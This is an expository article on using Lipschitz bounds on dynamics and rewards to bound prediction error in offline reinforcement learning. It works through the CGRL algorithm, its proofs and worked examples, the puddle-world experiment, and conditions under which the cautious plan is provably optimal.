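# Using known limits on how fast dynamics and rewards change to bound prediction error in learned control

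## What does it mean to know how fast dynamics and rewards can change?

Optimal control is the study of how to steer a system over time so that some total, such as energy used or distance covered, is as low or as high as possible. Reinforcement learning has the same aim but works from experience, without written equations for the system. Some theory that combines the two fields assumes that a system's response cannot change arbitrarily fast as its situation changes. A Lipschitz bound is a number that caps this rate of change. With such a bound and a set of recordings, a planner can calculate how wrong its guesses about untried situations might be.

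### The control problem

Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, in *A Cautious Approach to Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, work with a simple version of the problem. A system occupies a state x, which for a vehicle might be its position and speed. At each of T steps the planner picks an action u from a finite list. The system then yields a reward, the number ρ(x, u), and moves to a next state, f(x, u). The rule f is the dynamics, and T is the horizon. A plan is a sequence of T actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way:

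return = ρ(x₀, u₀) + ρ(x₁, u₁) + … + ρ(x_{T−1}, u_{T−1}), where xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ).

The system is deterministic, but the planner has no access to f or ρ, only to a file of recorded transitions. Each transition consists of a state, the action taken there, the reward received and the next state. Every action appears in the file at least once. The planner must find a plan whose return from a given starting state is as close as possible to the best attainable.

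Position and speed vary continuously, so a plan will pass almost entirely through states that are not in the recorded data. If the state were instead one of twenty squares on a board, someone could complete the data by trying every action on every square. With continuous states, the planner must generalise, and its errors carry forward because a wrong prediction of the state after one step makes the next prediction start from the wrong state.

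A learner that can still experiment can try an action whose outcome it is unsure of and see what happens. In offline reinforcement learning, the dataset is fixed, so the learner cannot do this. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that online learning can be unsafe because it explores, while offline learning can be unsafe because it cannot verify its extrapolations.

### Why a fitted model carries no error limit

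The usual way to generalise from recorded transitions is to fit a function approximator, such as a neural network or a collection of decision trees, and use its predictions where there are no data. Fonteneau and colleagues point out that the approximator treats a poorly covered region as if it resembled the nearest well-covered one. A planner that maximises predicted return may then choose actions that lead into the poorly covered region because the prediction there is favourable, even though the real system may behave very badly there.

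*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proved that networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, extrapolate linearly, so they miss most nonlinear targets outside the training range. They succeed when the target is linear and the training data cover all directions, but the user cannot tell from the data whether this is the case. The network's confidence is not much help either. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that ReLU networks can produce arbitrarily high-confidence predictions far from their data.

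*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) shows this effect on a planner. The researchers trained networks on standard offline datasets to predict the future return of each action, then searched for the action with the highest prediction. In a dataset from a simulated hopping robot, the recorded actions had an average size of 0.62 out of a maximum of 1, while the actions the network rated best averaged 0.95. On three other datasets, the recorded actions averaged between 0.81 and 0.84, and the top-rated actions averaged 0.98 or 0.99. The search chose actions near the edge of the permitted range, where there were few or no data to correct the predictions.

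Function approximators often predict well, but they don't provide a bound on how far off each prediction can be.

### The two inequalities

To get such a number one has to assume something about f and ρ. Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, make the reason plain: with no assumption at all, even perfect measurements leave an unbounded set of functions that fit them, and no error limit follows from any method. The Lipschitz assumption is among the weakest that will do. It consists of two inequalities, which must hold for every action u and every pair of states x and z. The first limits the dynamics:

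‖f(x, u) − f(z, u)‖ ≤ L_f · ‖x − z‖

The other limits the reward, with a constant of its own:

|ρ(x, u) − ρ(z, u)| ≤ L_ρ · ‖x − z‖

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the distance between states. If L_f is 2 and two copies of the system are in states 0.1 apart, the same action takes them to states at most 0.2 apart. The second inequality bounds the difference in rewards in the same way. Both inequalities apply only when the action is the same, so they can relate braking here to braking a little further on, but not braking to accelerating. This matters little when there are only a few actions. For controls that vary continuously, *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Neural Optimal Control* (Strong, Surya and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate constant for the effect of changing the control while the state stays fixed.

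For a function of one variable, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope. The sine function has constant 1. The square function has no finite constant on the whole line, since it keeps getting steeper, but on the interval from 0 to 10 its constant is 20. A function with a jump has no finite constant on any interval that contains the jump.

If 20 satisfies the inequality, so does any larger number. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number that satisfies it, and a Lipschitz bound is any number at least that large. The guarantees in this field need only a bound. For example, *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes a constant that is "known (but not necessarily tight)". A needlessly large bound is still valid, but it weakens every conclusion drawn from it.

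A valid bound can be much larger than necessary. In the test problem of Fonteneau and colleagues, a robot crosses a plane in steps of 0.1, so each action shifts the state by a fixed amount and L_f is exactly 1. Their bound on how fast the reward changes is about 1.37 million. The slope of their printed reward formula stays below 18,000, so a bound more than seventy times smaller would also have been valid.

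The Lipschitz constant also depends on the units and the norm. Suppose a vehicle coasts for a tenth of a second, so that its speed stays the same and its new position is the old one plus 0.1 times its speed. With position in metres and speed in metres per second, the Lipschitz constant of this rule is about 1.05 under Euclidean distance and 1.1 under the norm that takes the larger of the two coordinate differences. If position is in centimetres and speed is still in metres per second, the Euclidean constant rises to about 10.1, although the vehicle has not changed. A Lipschitz constant quoted without its units and norm therefore means little. Milanese and Novara rescale each input according to how strongly the output responds to it, so that a steep response to one input does not force a large constant on all the others.

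### How much knowledge is this?

Fonteneau and colleagues call Lipschitz bounds "weak prior knowledge". The description is fair, because a Lipschitz bound can't be used to predict the next state without recorded data, while a full model gives the next state exactly for every state and action and makes the recordings unnecessary. But Strong and colleagues note that knowing or estimating Lipschitz constants takes far less modelling effort than identifying f, and that such coarse information is often available when a model is not.

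*Convex computation of cost bounds for data-driven nonlinear optimal control* (Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and Olaru, 2026) assumes that the engineer knows how the system drifts without control input but not how strongly the controls act on it. The unknown part is a matrix that varies with the state, and the paper assumes a Lipschitz bound only for this matrix. A recording made with one control input then limits the matrix's effect on inputs in that direction, but not in other directions. The set of matrices compatible with the data becomes bounded once the recorded inputs span all control directions.

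Knowing a system's structure can narrow the possibilities even further. If a system is linear, with n state variables and m inputs, a single noise-free recording of sufficiently varied behaviour determines it everywhere, and n + m steps can be enough. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) places Lipschitz-based guarantees between structural methods like this and statistical ones. Statistical methods assume less about the system, but with finitely many samples their conclusions have some probability of failing in a new case. For a deterministic system whose samples cover the whole region of interest, a Lipschitz bound removes that probability, but the number of samples needed for coverage grows exponentially with the dimension of the space.

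Distance from the data is also a rough guide to what one can know. Rocha and colleagues built a test in which a learner that had found the exact underlying rule could answer 56.3% of the distant queries from the training data alone. Distance-based uncertainty estimates were highest for those same queries. A Lipschitz bound has the same limitation because it doesn't use any pattern in the data beyond the cap on slope.

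### From one measurement to an envelope

Suppose f takes one number as input and returns one number, f(2) has been measured as 5, and L = 3 is a valid bound on how fast f can change. The point 2.5 is 0.5 away from 2, so f(2.5) can differ from 5 by at most 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Hence f(2.5) lies between 3.5 and 6.5.

A second measurement, f(3) = 5.5, is also 0.5 away and by itself limits f(2.5) to the range from 4 to 7. Combined with the limit from the first measurement, this puts f(2.5) between 4 and 6.5, which raises the lower bound and leaves the upper bound unchanged.

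| What is known | Range for f(2.5) |
|---|---|
| f(2) = 5, L = 3 | 3.5 to 6.5 |
| f(2) = 5 and f(3) = 5.5, L = 3 | 4 to 6.5 |
| f(2) = 5 and f(3) = 5.5, L = 1 | 5 to 5.5 |

With L = 1, the same two measurements leave a range of only 0.5, a fifth of the width at L = 3, so better prior knowledge can narrow the range as more data would. At L = 0.5 the range shrinks to the single value 5.25. Below that, no function fits both points, so the bound must be wrong. The range widens quickly away from the data. At x = 10, with L = 3, it runs from −15.5 to 26.5. A straight line through the two measurements would give 9 there, without any indication of this uncertainty.

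The calculation extends to any number of measurements. If the inputs are x₁, x₂, … and the measured outputs are y₁, y₂, …, then at any x the true value lies between a floor and a ceiling:

floor(x) = the largest of the values yᵢ − L · ‖x − xᵢ‖

ceiling(x) = the smallest of the values yᵢ + L · ‖x − xᵢ‖

Each measurement contributes a cone that opens upwards and a cone that opens downwards. At each point, the upper envelope is the lowest of the upward cones, and the lower envelope is the highest of the downward cones. Milanese and Novara developed this construction for system identification, which means building models of machines and processes from measured inputs and outputs, and tested it on systems including a water heater and a vehicle suspension. They called the approach set membership because it tracks the set of all functions that agree with the data and respect the bound. They also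 proved that the envelopes are the tightest possible. The upper envelope passes through the data and never exceeds the permitted slope, so once its corners are rounded off, by as little as one likes, it could be the true function. Any lower upper bound would therefore exclude a function that might be the right one.

The same construction is also called Lipschitz interpolation. *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control* (Calliess, 2017) combines these lines of work and shows how to add further knowledge about the function. For example, if the function can never be negative, the lower bound becomes zero wherever the formula would put it below zero, and the range at x = 10 above becomes 0 to 26.5.

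For a control problem, one applies the envelopes separately for each action. *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) does this by selecting the transitions that share an action and bounding each coordinate of the next state. The same method bounds rewards, with L_ρ in place of L_f. One can also bound the next state as a whole. Each transition then confines it to a ball around the recorded next state, with a radius of L_f times the distance between the starting states. The true next state lies in the intersection of all the balls.

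### A limit on inference, without a prediction

If a single number is needed, the midpoint between floor and ceiling is a natural choice. Milanese and Novara proved that no other estimate has a smaller guaranteed error, which is half the gap. In the example with L = 3, the midpoint at 2.5 is 5.25, and the guaranteed error is 1.25. As the input goes from 2 to 3, the midpoint stays at 5 until about 2.42, climbs at the maximum slope of 3 until about 2.58, and then stays at 5.5. The measurements give no evidence of such a step. The midpoint has this shape because it is chosen to minimise the worst possible error, not to match what the true function probably looks like.

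Within these intervals, the value at one point also limits the values at others. With L = 3, the value at 2.4 may be as low as 3.8 and the value at 2.6 as high as 6.7, but no single function can do both, since its output can change by at most 0.6 between those points. The data and the bounds together therefore describe a set of whole functions. In a control problem, each pair of dynamics and reward functions that agrees with every recorded transition and respects both Lipschitz bounds is a compatible environment. If the bounds are valid, the real system is one of these, but the bounds give no reason to think any of them more likely than another. A planner therefore needs a separate rule for choosing actions when any of them could be the real system. The 2010 algorithm CGRL follows the cautious rule of judging each plan by a return that the plan is certain to reach in every compatible environment.

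## How do such bounds give a plan a guaranteed return?

CGRL grew out of a medical problem. Doctors who treat chronic illnesses such as HIV infection or depression make a series of decisions, each based on how the patient has responded so far. Researchers call a set of rules for these decisions a dynamic treatment regime, and they want to derive good ones from the records of earlier patients. Fonteneau (2011) points out in *Contributions to Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* that people in medicine expect strong guarantees on how a treatment will perform, but algorithms that learn from a fixed set of records usually give none.

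In *Inferring bounds on the performance of a control policy from a sample of trajectories* (2009), Raphael Fonteneau, Susan Murphy, Louis Wehenkel and Damien Ernst showed how to calculate a lower limit on the return of an already chosen control policy. Their 2010 paper used this limit to build CGRL, a method for choosing a plan, and their 2011 chapter set out the worst-case problem that CGRL solves approximately.

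### The worst return

*Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, by Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, represents each compatible environment as a pair (f′, ρ′), where the dynamics f′ and rewards ρ′ respect the Lipschitz bounds and reproduce every recorded transition.

A plan has a definite return in each compatible environment. Its worst return is the lowest of these:

worst return of a plan = the minimum, over all compatible (f′, ρ′), of the plan's return under f′ and ρ′

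This minimum exists when the state space is closed and bounded, so every plan has at least one least favourable environment, which may differ from plan to plan. The planner searches for the plan whose worst return is highest.

Computing the worst return means searching a space of functions, and even an equivalent problem with finitely many variables is hard to solve. The authors therefore replace the worst return with a number that is easier to compute and never exceeds it. For any plan:

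computed guarantee ≤ worst return ≤ actual return

This makes the method cautious twice over. It assumes the least favourable environment, and then it underestimates the return there.

### Stitching recorded transitions together

If the recorded data contain an unbroken run that begins in the starting state and uses exactly the planned actions, the plan's return is exactly the sum of the rewards in that run, because the system is deterministic.

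Usually there is no such run, so CGRL builds an imitation of one from single transitions. For each step of the plan, it takes a recorded transition with the right action, then joins these transitions in order. A transition rarely ends exactly where the next one begins, but the two states are close. In CGRL, the resulting sequence is called a "broken" trajectory, and it may use the same transition more than once.

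Let the transition chosen for step t start in state sₜ, earn reward rₜ and end in state eₜ. The jump before step t is the distance from eₜ₋₁ to sₜ. For the first step, it is the distance from the system's starting state x₀ to s₀, so e₋₁ stands for x₀. The guarantee is the sum of the recorded rewards minus a penalty for each jump:

guaranteed return = the sum over t = 0, …, T−1 of [ rₜ − L_Q(T−t) · ‖eₜ₋₁ − sₜ‖ ]

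L_Q(N) = L_ρ · (1 + L_f + L_f² + … + L_f^(N−1))

N is the number of steps still to come, including the current one. The weight L_Q(N) comes from comparing two copies of the system that start a distance d apart and receive the same N actions. Their first rewards differ by at most L_ρ · d. After one step the copies are at most L_f · d apart, so their second rewards differ by at most L_ρ · L_f · d. Each further step multiplies the limit by L_f, and adding up all N limits gives L_Q(N) · d. An early jump lowers the guaranteed return more than a late one of the same length because it can affect more of the rewards.

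Many broken trajectories may fit the same plan. Each gives a valid guarantee, so the planner can keep the highest. Fonteneau points out that new recordings can therefore never lower a plan's guarantee, because the old broken trajectories remain available.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof has two parts. The first makes the argument about two copies exact. Take any compatible environment, and let V_N(x) be the sum of rewards when the system starts in x and the last N actions of the plan follow. The claim is that for all states x and z:

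|V_N(x) − V_N(z)| ≤ L_Q(N) · ‖x − z‖

For N = 1, V₁ is a single reward, and the claim is just the Lipschitz inequality for rewards, since L_Q(1) = L_ρ.

Now suppose the claim holds for some N. A run of N + 1 steps earns one reward and then continues for N steps from the next state, so V_{N+1}(x) = ρ′(x, u) + V_N(f′(x, u)). If x and z are a distance d apart, the first rewards differ by at most L_ρ · d. The next states are at most L_f · d apart, so by assumption the remaining sums differ by at most L_Q(N) · L_f · d. The total difference is at most (L_ρ + L_f · L_Q(N)) · d, which equals L_Q(N+1) · d. The claim therefore holds for N + 1, and hence for every N up to T.

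The second part walks along the broken trajectory. The plan's return is V_T(x₀). Moving from x₀ to the recorded state s₀ changes it by at most L_Q(T) · ‖x₀ − s₀‖, so:

V_T(x₀) ≥ V_T(s₀) − L_Q(T) · ‖x₀ − s₀‖

The first step from s₀ is certain because every compatible environment reproduces the recording. The reward is r₀ and the next state is e₀, so V_T(s₀) = r₀ + V_{T−1}(e₀). The same two moves then apply to V_{T−1}(e₀). Jumping from e₀ to s₁ subtracts L_Q(T−1) times the distance between them, and the recorded step from s₁ adds r₁ and leads to e₁. After T rounds no steps remain, and the accumulated terms give the formula for the guaranteed return.

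The proof uses only the two Lipschitz inequalities and the agreement with the recordings, so it holds in every compatible environment, including the real system.

### An example with three transitions

Let the state be a position on a line, with L_f = L_ρ = 1, a horizon of two steps and a start at 0. The file contains one transition for each of three actions:

| Action | Recorded state | Reward | Next state |
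|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.5 | 2 | 0.0 |
| c | 2.0 | 3 | 2.0 |

These must be three different actions. If a and b were the same action, two states only 0.4 apart would earn rewards that differ by 1, which is impossible when L_ρ = 1.

The weights are L_Q(2) = 2 for the first jump and L_Q(1) = 1 for the second. The plan (c, c) has the highest stitched reward, 3 + 3 = 6. But its first jump, from 0 to 2.0, has length 2 and costs 4. The second jump has length zero, because c ends where it began. The guarantee is therefore 2. The plan (a, b) has a stitched reward of only 3, and its jumps are short: from 0 to 0.1, which costs 0.2, and from 0.6 to 0.5, which costs 0.1. It guarantees 2.7, the most of all nine plans:

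| First action | then a | then b | then c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| b | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| c | −1.9 | −0.5 | 2.0 |

The plan (c, c) can earn as little as its computed guarantee of 2. Suppose that action c leaves the state x unchanged and gives a reward of 1 + x. This respects both bounds and fits the recording, in which c gives a reward of 3 at 2.0 and the state stays at 2.0. Starting from 0, (c, c) then earns 1 at each step, for a total of 2. Similarly, (a, b) earns exactly 2.7 in some compatible environment. The computed guarantees for these two plans therefore equal their worst returns, which is not true in general.

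If L_ρ doubles to 2, both weights double. The guarantee of (a, b) falls to 2.4, and that of (c, c) falls to −2. The data have not changed, so the whole drop comes from weaker prior knowledge.

Adding the penalties instead of subtracting them gives an upper limit on the return, by the same proof. *Batch mode reinforcement learning based on the synthesis of artificial trajectories* (Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, 2012) presents both limits. A plan's upper limit is the lowest value given by any matching broken trajectory. In the example, the return of (a, b) must lie between 2.7 and 3.3, while that of (c, c) may lie anywhere between 2 and 10. A planner that maximised the upper limit would start with c. The 2011 chapter suggests computing both the cautious and the optimistic plan, since further exploration may be unnecessary if they agree.

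### Finding the best plan without trying them all

With three transitions and two steps, there are nine broken trajectories to check. In general, n transitions and T steps give n to the power T, which is too many to check one by one for any realistic dataset. CGRL avoids checking them all by treating the problem as a search for the best path through a network.

The network has one layer for each step of the plan, and each layer contains every recorded transition. A link from transition i in one layer to transition j in the next has a score equal to the reward of j minus the penalty for jumping from the end of i to the start of j. The best broken trajectory is the path with the highest total score. Reversing the signs of the scores makes this a shortest-path problem, which CGRL solves with the Viterbi algorithm.

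The algorithm works backwards. Let best(t, i) be the most that the steps after t can contribute if the broken trajectory uses transition i at step t. After the last step nothing remains, so best(T−1, i) = 0. For earlier steps:

best(t, i) = the maximum over j of [ reward of j − L_Q(T−t−1) · (distance from end of i to start of j) + best(t+1, j) ]

The algorithm also records which j gave the maximum. At the starting state, it repeats the calculation with x₀ in place of the end of i and L_Q(T) as the weight. The maximum from this last calculation is the guaranteed return, and following the recorded choices forward gives the actions.

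In the example, the best second step after a is b, which contributes 1.9. After b it is also b, which contributes 1.5, and after c it is c, which contributes 3. Adding the first steps' contributions of 0.8 for a, 1.0 for b and −1 for c gives totals of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.0, so the algorithm returns the plan (a, b) without adding up all nine combinations.

The search doesn't have to list the possible plans, because each broken trajectory already contains a sequence of actions. Each step of the horizon T requires comparing all n transitions with all n possible successors, so the running time grows in proportion to n²T. Fonteneau and colleagues expected the running time to become a burden for a system that keeps collecting data, and they proposed discarding transitions that matter little for the current starting state.

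### How the penalty grows with the horizon

The weight of a jump depends on the sum 1 + L_f + L_f² + …, with one term for each remaining step. If L_f is below 1, nearby states move closer together under the same action. The sum then never exceeds 1/(1 − L_f), however long the plan. If L_f is exactly 1, the sum equals the number of remaining steps. If L_f is above 1, it grows exponentially. For a plan of 25 steps with L_ρ = 1, the figures are:

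| L_f | Weight of the first jump | Loss from a first jump of 0.01 | Size of 25 equal jumps that together cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.3 | 0.093 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.003 |
| 1.5 | 50,500 | 505 | 0.0000066 |

Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge that when L_f is above 1, as in an unstable system, the guarantee can become very low over a long horizon. They reply that the weights multiply the jumps, so the loss stays small even over many steps if each transition begins close to where the previous one ended.

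The last column of the table shows how small the jumps must be. For L_f up to 1, a reasonably dense set of recordings can supply jumps that small. For L_f = 1.5, scattered transitions rarely can, so the guarantee depends on long unbroken recordings. Each transition in such a recording starts exactly where the previous one ended, so only the first jump, from the system's starting state to the start of the recording, lowers the guaranteed return. A first jump of 0.01 still lowers it by 505.

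The formula can also give a penalty larger than any possible difference between two returns. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, two returns over 25 steps can't differ by more than 25. The penalty can still be 505, because the formula uses only the rate at which rewards change and not their range.

The guarantee depends only on the jumps along one route. Large gaps in the data elsewhere don't affect it, so CGRL can give a good guarantee for some starting states even when much of the state space has no data. The chapter contrasts this with a guarantee for fitted Q iteration, a standard offline method, when it uses certain smooth approximators. That guarantee equals the predicted return minus a term that contains the square of the horizon and the sample sparsity, which is the largest gap anywhere in the data. The chapter describes this guarantee as likely to be very conservative when data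 are sparse. Sample sparsity still matters for CGRL, because the cautious plan is provably optimal once the sparsity is small enough.

### Plans and feedback

CGRL produces an open-loop plan, which fixes all the actions in advance. The 2009 bound, whose derivation Fonteneau reprints, was for a feedback policy h, which chooses each action from the current time and state. It assumes that actions are continuous and that the dynamics and rewards are Lipschitz in the state and action together. The policy also needs a Lipschitz bound, L_h, which limits how sharply its action changes with the state. The length of each jump is the distance between the states plus the distance between the recorded action and the action h would have chosen.

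In the weights, L_f(1 + L_h) replaces L_f, because a difference in state now affects the next state both directly and through the action. This can penalise feedback that reduces deviations. Suppose the next state is x + u and the policy is u = −x/2. Then L_f = 1 and L_h = 0.5, so the growth factor is 1.5, as in the last row of the table. But the next state is x/2, so differences between states halve at every step. The bound doesn't reflect this because it uses only the size of the policy's response, not its direction, which here opposes the deviation.

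Another way to bring in feedback is to run CGRL again after every step, starting from the state the system has actually reached, and to carry out only the first action of each new plan. Fonteneau and colleagues proposed this as future work. In a deterministic system, replanning can't lower the guaranteed return. The first reward may fall short of the recorded one by up to L_ρ times the first jump, and the system may end up as far as L_f times the first jump from where the recorded transition ended. The original penalty on the first jump already covers both. The reward received plus the new guarantee is therefore at least as high as the old guarantee, and it is often higher because one more state is now known exactly.

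### The puddle-world experiment

One test of CGRL uses a variant of puddle world, a standard benchmark in which a robot crosses a plane. The robot starts at (0.35, 0.65) and takes 25 steps of length 0.1, each left, right, up or down. Rewards peak at about 32 around the point (1, 1). The best route goes around a puddle that lies between the start and this point. The puddle is formed by two long, narrow strips, one horizontal and one vertical, and the reward falls below −600 where they cross.

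The full dataset covers the area the robot can reach in 25 steps. It records all four actions at each state in a 203 by 203 grid, with states about 0.025 apart, for a total of 164,836 transitions. A second dataset omits every transition that starts inside either of two rectangles laid over the puddle. This removes only 208 of the 41,209 grid states, but the data from those states showed the danger.

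Fonteneau and colleagues ran CGRL and fitted Q iteration on both datasets. Fitted Q iteration works backwards from the last step. It trains a function approximator (here, a collection of randomised decision trees) to predict the final reward from the state and action, then uses those predictions to build training targets for the last two steps, then the last three, and so on. The policy picks the action with the highest prediction.

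With the full data, the two methods produced very similar routes round the puddle and similar returns. When the data from the puddle were removed, CGRL still went round it, but fitted Q iteration drove the robot straight through because its approximator had filled the gap with the properties of the surrounding states, where the rewards were harmless. The paper suggests that other methods that average nearby data would probably do the same, but it did not test any.

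CGRL succeeds because of the grid's geometry. A step of 0.1 is slightly longer than four grid spacings, so each recorded transition ends about 0.0015 from a grid state. On the full grid, the best broken trajectory therefore has jumps of the same lengths for every plan. The penalties are equal, so CGRL chooses the plan with the highest stitched reward. Deleting the puddle leaves gaps about 0.12 wide, more than one step, and a broken trajectory can cross such a gap only with a longer jump. Under the experiment's large reward constant, no reward on the plane could offset the penalty for that jump.

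CGRL would therefore have avoided a gap of the same shape over dry ground just as strictly, because nothing in its data marked the missing region as dangerous. Avoiding gaps is right if they tend to be places that earlier operators avoided for good reason, but it can rule out the best route if the data are missing by accident.

The guaranteed return was a much weaker result than the route. The paper calls it "rather conservative", and with the reward constant used there, it lies below the return of even the worst possible plan, so it was useless as a guarantee of performance. This did not spoil the ranking of plans, because the penalties were nearly the same for every plan that stayed on the grid. On irregular data the penalties would differ from plan to plan, and an oversized constant could then lead CGRL to choose a route with plenty of data but poor rewards. The dynamics were also easy,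 because L_f is 1 and errors therefore do not grow.

The medical application is less developed. *Dynamic Treatment Regimes using Reinforcement Learning*, a conference poster by Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, presents a preliminary run on HIV treatment. CGRL computed a treatment schedule using data from the course of one patient who missed antiretroviral therapy about once every eight days. In 2011 Fonteneau still listed tests on actual clinical data as future work. The proof requires that the same state and action always lead to the same result, but clinical data are often noisy and incomplete, and two patients with the same measurements may respond differently to the same drug.

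## How much data makes the cautious plan provably optimal?

CGRL picks the plan with the highest guaranteed return, which is not always the best plan. A better plan may have a lower guarantee only because its route crosses states with few recordings. Denser data brings the guarantees closer to the true returns. Fonteneau and colleagues proved a limit on the remaining difference and showed that, above a certain density, CGRL always chooses an optimal plan.

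### Sample sparsity

The sample sparsity, α*, measures the largest gap in the data. For each state and action, consider the distance from that state to the nearest recorded state where that action was tried. α* is the largest of these distances. If α* is 0.1, the data contains a trial of every action within 0.1 of every state, so a smaller α* means denser data. Some later papers call α* dispersion.

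The state space must be bounded, since otherwise some states would lie arbitrarily far from any finite set of recordings. A single rarely recorded action also makes α* large. If the file holds a thousand recordings of braking and one of accelerating, the accelerating one determines α*.

### How far a guarantee can fall short

The tightness theorem holds for every plan:

true return − guaranteed return ≤ C · α*

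C = T · L_ρ + (1 + L_f) · (L_Q(1) + L_Q(2) + … + L_Q(T))

The numbers L_Q(N) are the weights that CGRL puts on jumps between recorded transitions. The proof of the theorem follows the states x₀, x₁, … that the real system would pass through under the plan. At each step, among the recorded transitions that use the planned action, it picks the one whose starting state sₜ is nearest to xₜ. This sₜ is at most α* away from xₜ, so the recorded reward differs from the real one by at most L_ρ · α*. Over T steps, these differences add up to at most T · L_ρ · α*, which is the first part of the formula.

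The second part of C · α* comes from the jumps. The transition chosen for the previous step started within α* of xₜ₋₁, so it ended within L_f · α* of xₜ. The next transition starts within α* of xₜ, so the jump between them is at most (1 + L_f) · α*. Multiplying this bound by each step's weight and summing over the steps gives the second part. CGRL searches all broken trajectories, including this one, so its guarantee is at least as good.

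The theorem shows that the guarantee converges to the true return as the gaps shrink to zero, but C can be very large. For a plan of 25 steps with L_ρ = 1, C is about 341 when L_f is 0.9, exactly 675 when L_f is 1, and about 379,000 when L_f is 1.5.

### Why dense data rule out every other plan

Let J* be the highest return that any plan achieves from the given starting state. Let ε be the difference between J* and the best return among the plans that are not optimal. The optimality theorem has one condition:

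if C · α* < ε, every plan that CGRL can output is optimal

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose CGRL outputs a plan that is not optimal. This plan earns at most J* − ε, and since a guarantee never exceeds the true return, its guarantee is also at most J* − ε. By the tightness theorem, an optimal plan has a guarantee of at least J* − C · α*, which is more than J* − ε. The optimal plan therefore has the higher guarantee, so CGRL would not have output the suboptimal one.

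The same inequalities also imply that, whatever the data, the plan CGRL chooses earns at least J* − C · α*, a bound that doesn't involve ε. A user who can tolerate a small loss only needs to make C · α* smaller than that loss.

### Counting the transitions for a simple system

*Min Max Generalization for Two-Stage Deterministic Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Fonteneau, Ernst and colleagues, 2012) tested several bounds on a linear system simple enough to work out by hand. The state has d coordinates, all starting at 0.5772. The action u is 0 or 0.1, and each step adds 3.1416 · u to every coordinate. The reward is the sum of the coordinates, and a plan has two steps. The number of transitions the optimality theorem needs here follows from the paper's definitions, though the paper doesn't calculate it.

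Both actions shift every state by a fixed amount, so L_f = 1. The reward changes fastest when all coordinates change together, which gives L_ρ = √d. The weights are then L_Q(1) = √d and L_Q(2) = 2√d, and

C = 2√d + 2 · (√d + 2√d) = 8√d

The first reward is the same for all plans, because it depends only on the starting state. The second reward is higher by 0.31416 · d if the first action was 0.1. The second action comes too late to affect any reward, so two of the four plans are optimal, and ε = 0.31416 · d.

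The published grids cover the unit cube, with coordinates 1/i, 2/i, …, 1 and both actions recorded at every grid point. The state farthest from the data is the corner where all coordinates are 0. It lies √d/i from the nearest grid point, so α* = √d/i. The condition becomes

8√d · √d/i < 0.31416 · d, or i > 25.5

Hence 26 points per dimension are enough, whatever d is. (The last state of a plan can lie outside the cube, but no action starts there, so it needs no data.) The total is 2 · 26^d transitions. Moving the grid by half a spacing, so that each point sits in the middle of its cell, halves α* and reduces the requirement to 13 points per dimension:

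| State dimensions | Transitions, published grid layout | Transitions, centred grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 26 |
| 2 | 1,352 | 338 |
| 3 | 35,152 | 4,394 |
| 4 | 913,952 | 57,122 |
| 6 | 617,831,552 | 9,653,618 |

The published experiments use two dimensions and at most 15 points per dimension, or 450 transitions. At that size, C · α* is about 1.07, which is larger than ε (about 0.63), so the theorem doesn't cover any of the paper's grids.

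Some exponential growth with dimension is unavoidable if a Lipschitz bound is all one knows. *Learning to Control in Metric Space with Optimal Regret* (2019) considers a learner that can experiment in a deterministic system over many episodes. Its proof uses a family of problems in which only one of many well-separated state-action pairs yields the reward, and the learner has to search for it. The learner's total loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of pairs, and the number of well-separated pairs that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

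Stronger assumptions can remove this growth. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) covers stochastic systems whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. It also assumes a positive gap, defined for single decisions rather than whole plans. With K recorded episodes, the loss then shrinks roughly as (log K)/K, and this rate doesn't depend on the size of the state space.

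The gap also affects the amount of data needed differently. In another setting, where outcomes are random, *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the number of trajectories needed can grow with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap can quadruple that number. Under the CGRL condition, halving ε requires halving α*, which takes about 2^d times as many transitions, or 64 times as many in six dimensions.

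### What the condition leaves out

The condition is sufficient but can be far from necessary. In the puddle-world experiment, the oversized reward constant makes C about 930 million, and even on the full grid C · α* is at least 16 million. No two plans in that world can differ in return by more than 24,000. CGRL still found a good route, although the theorem gives no reason to expect one.

Longer plans make the condition harder to meet because C grows at least in proportion to the horizon, while ε need not grow. If changing only the final action of an optimal plan makes the plan worse, the loss is the difference between two rewards from the same state, and ε can't be larger than that difference.

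A user also can't check the condition, because ε depends on the true returns of all plans. To prove a positive lower bound on ε, the user would have to distinguish the best plans from the rest, and would then no longer need the theorem.

ε also depends on the starting state. Suppose one plan is best from some starting states and another is best from others. Returns change continuously with the starting state, so the two plans tie somewhere on the border between these regions. Near the border their returns differ by arbitrarily little, so no finite dataset can satisfy the condition for all those starting states at once, but the loss there is small even if CGRL picks the wrong plan. The restriction to open-loop plans is less of a limitation, because in a deterministic system with a known starting state, the best fixed sequence of actions achieves as high a return as the best feedback policy.

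α* measures the largest gap in the data anywhere in the state space, but a plan's guarantee depends only on the data along its route. In the extreme case where the dataset contains one unbroken run of an optimal plan from the starting state, that plan's guarantee equals J*. No plan can earn more than J*, so no guarantee can be higher. CGRL therefore outputs an optimal plan, however sparse the rest of the data are.

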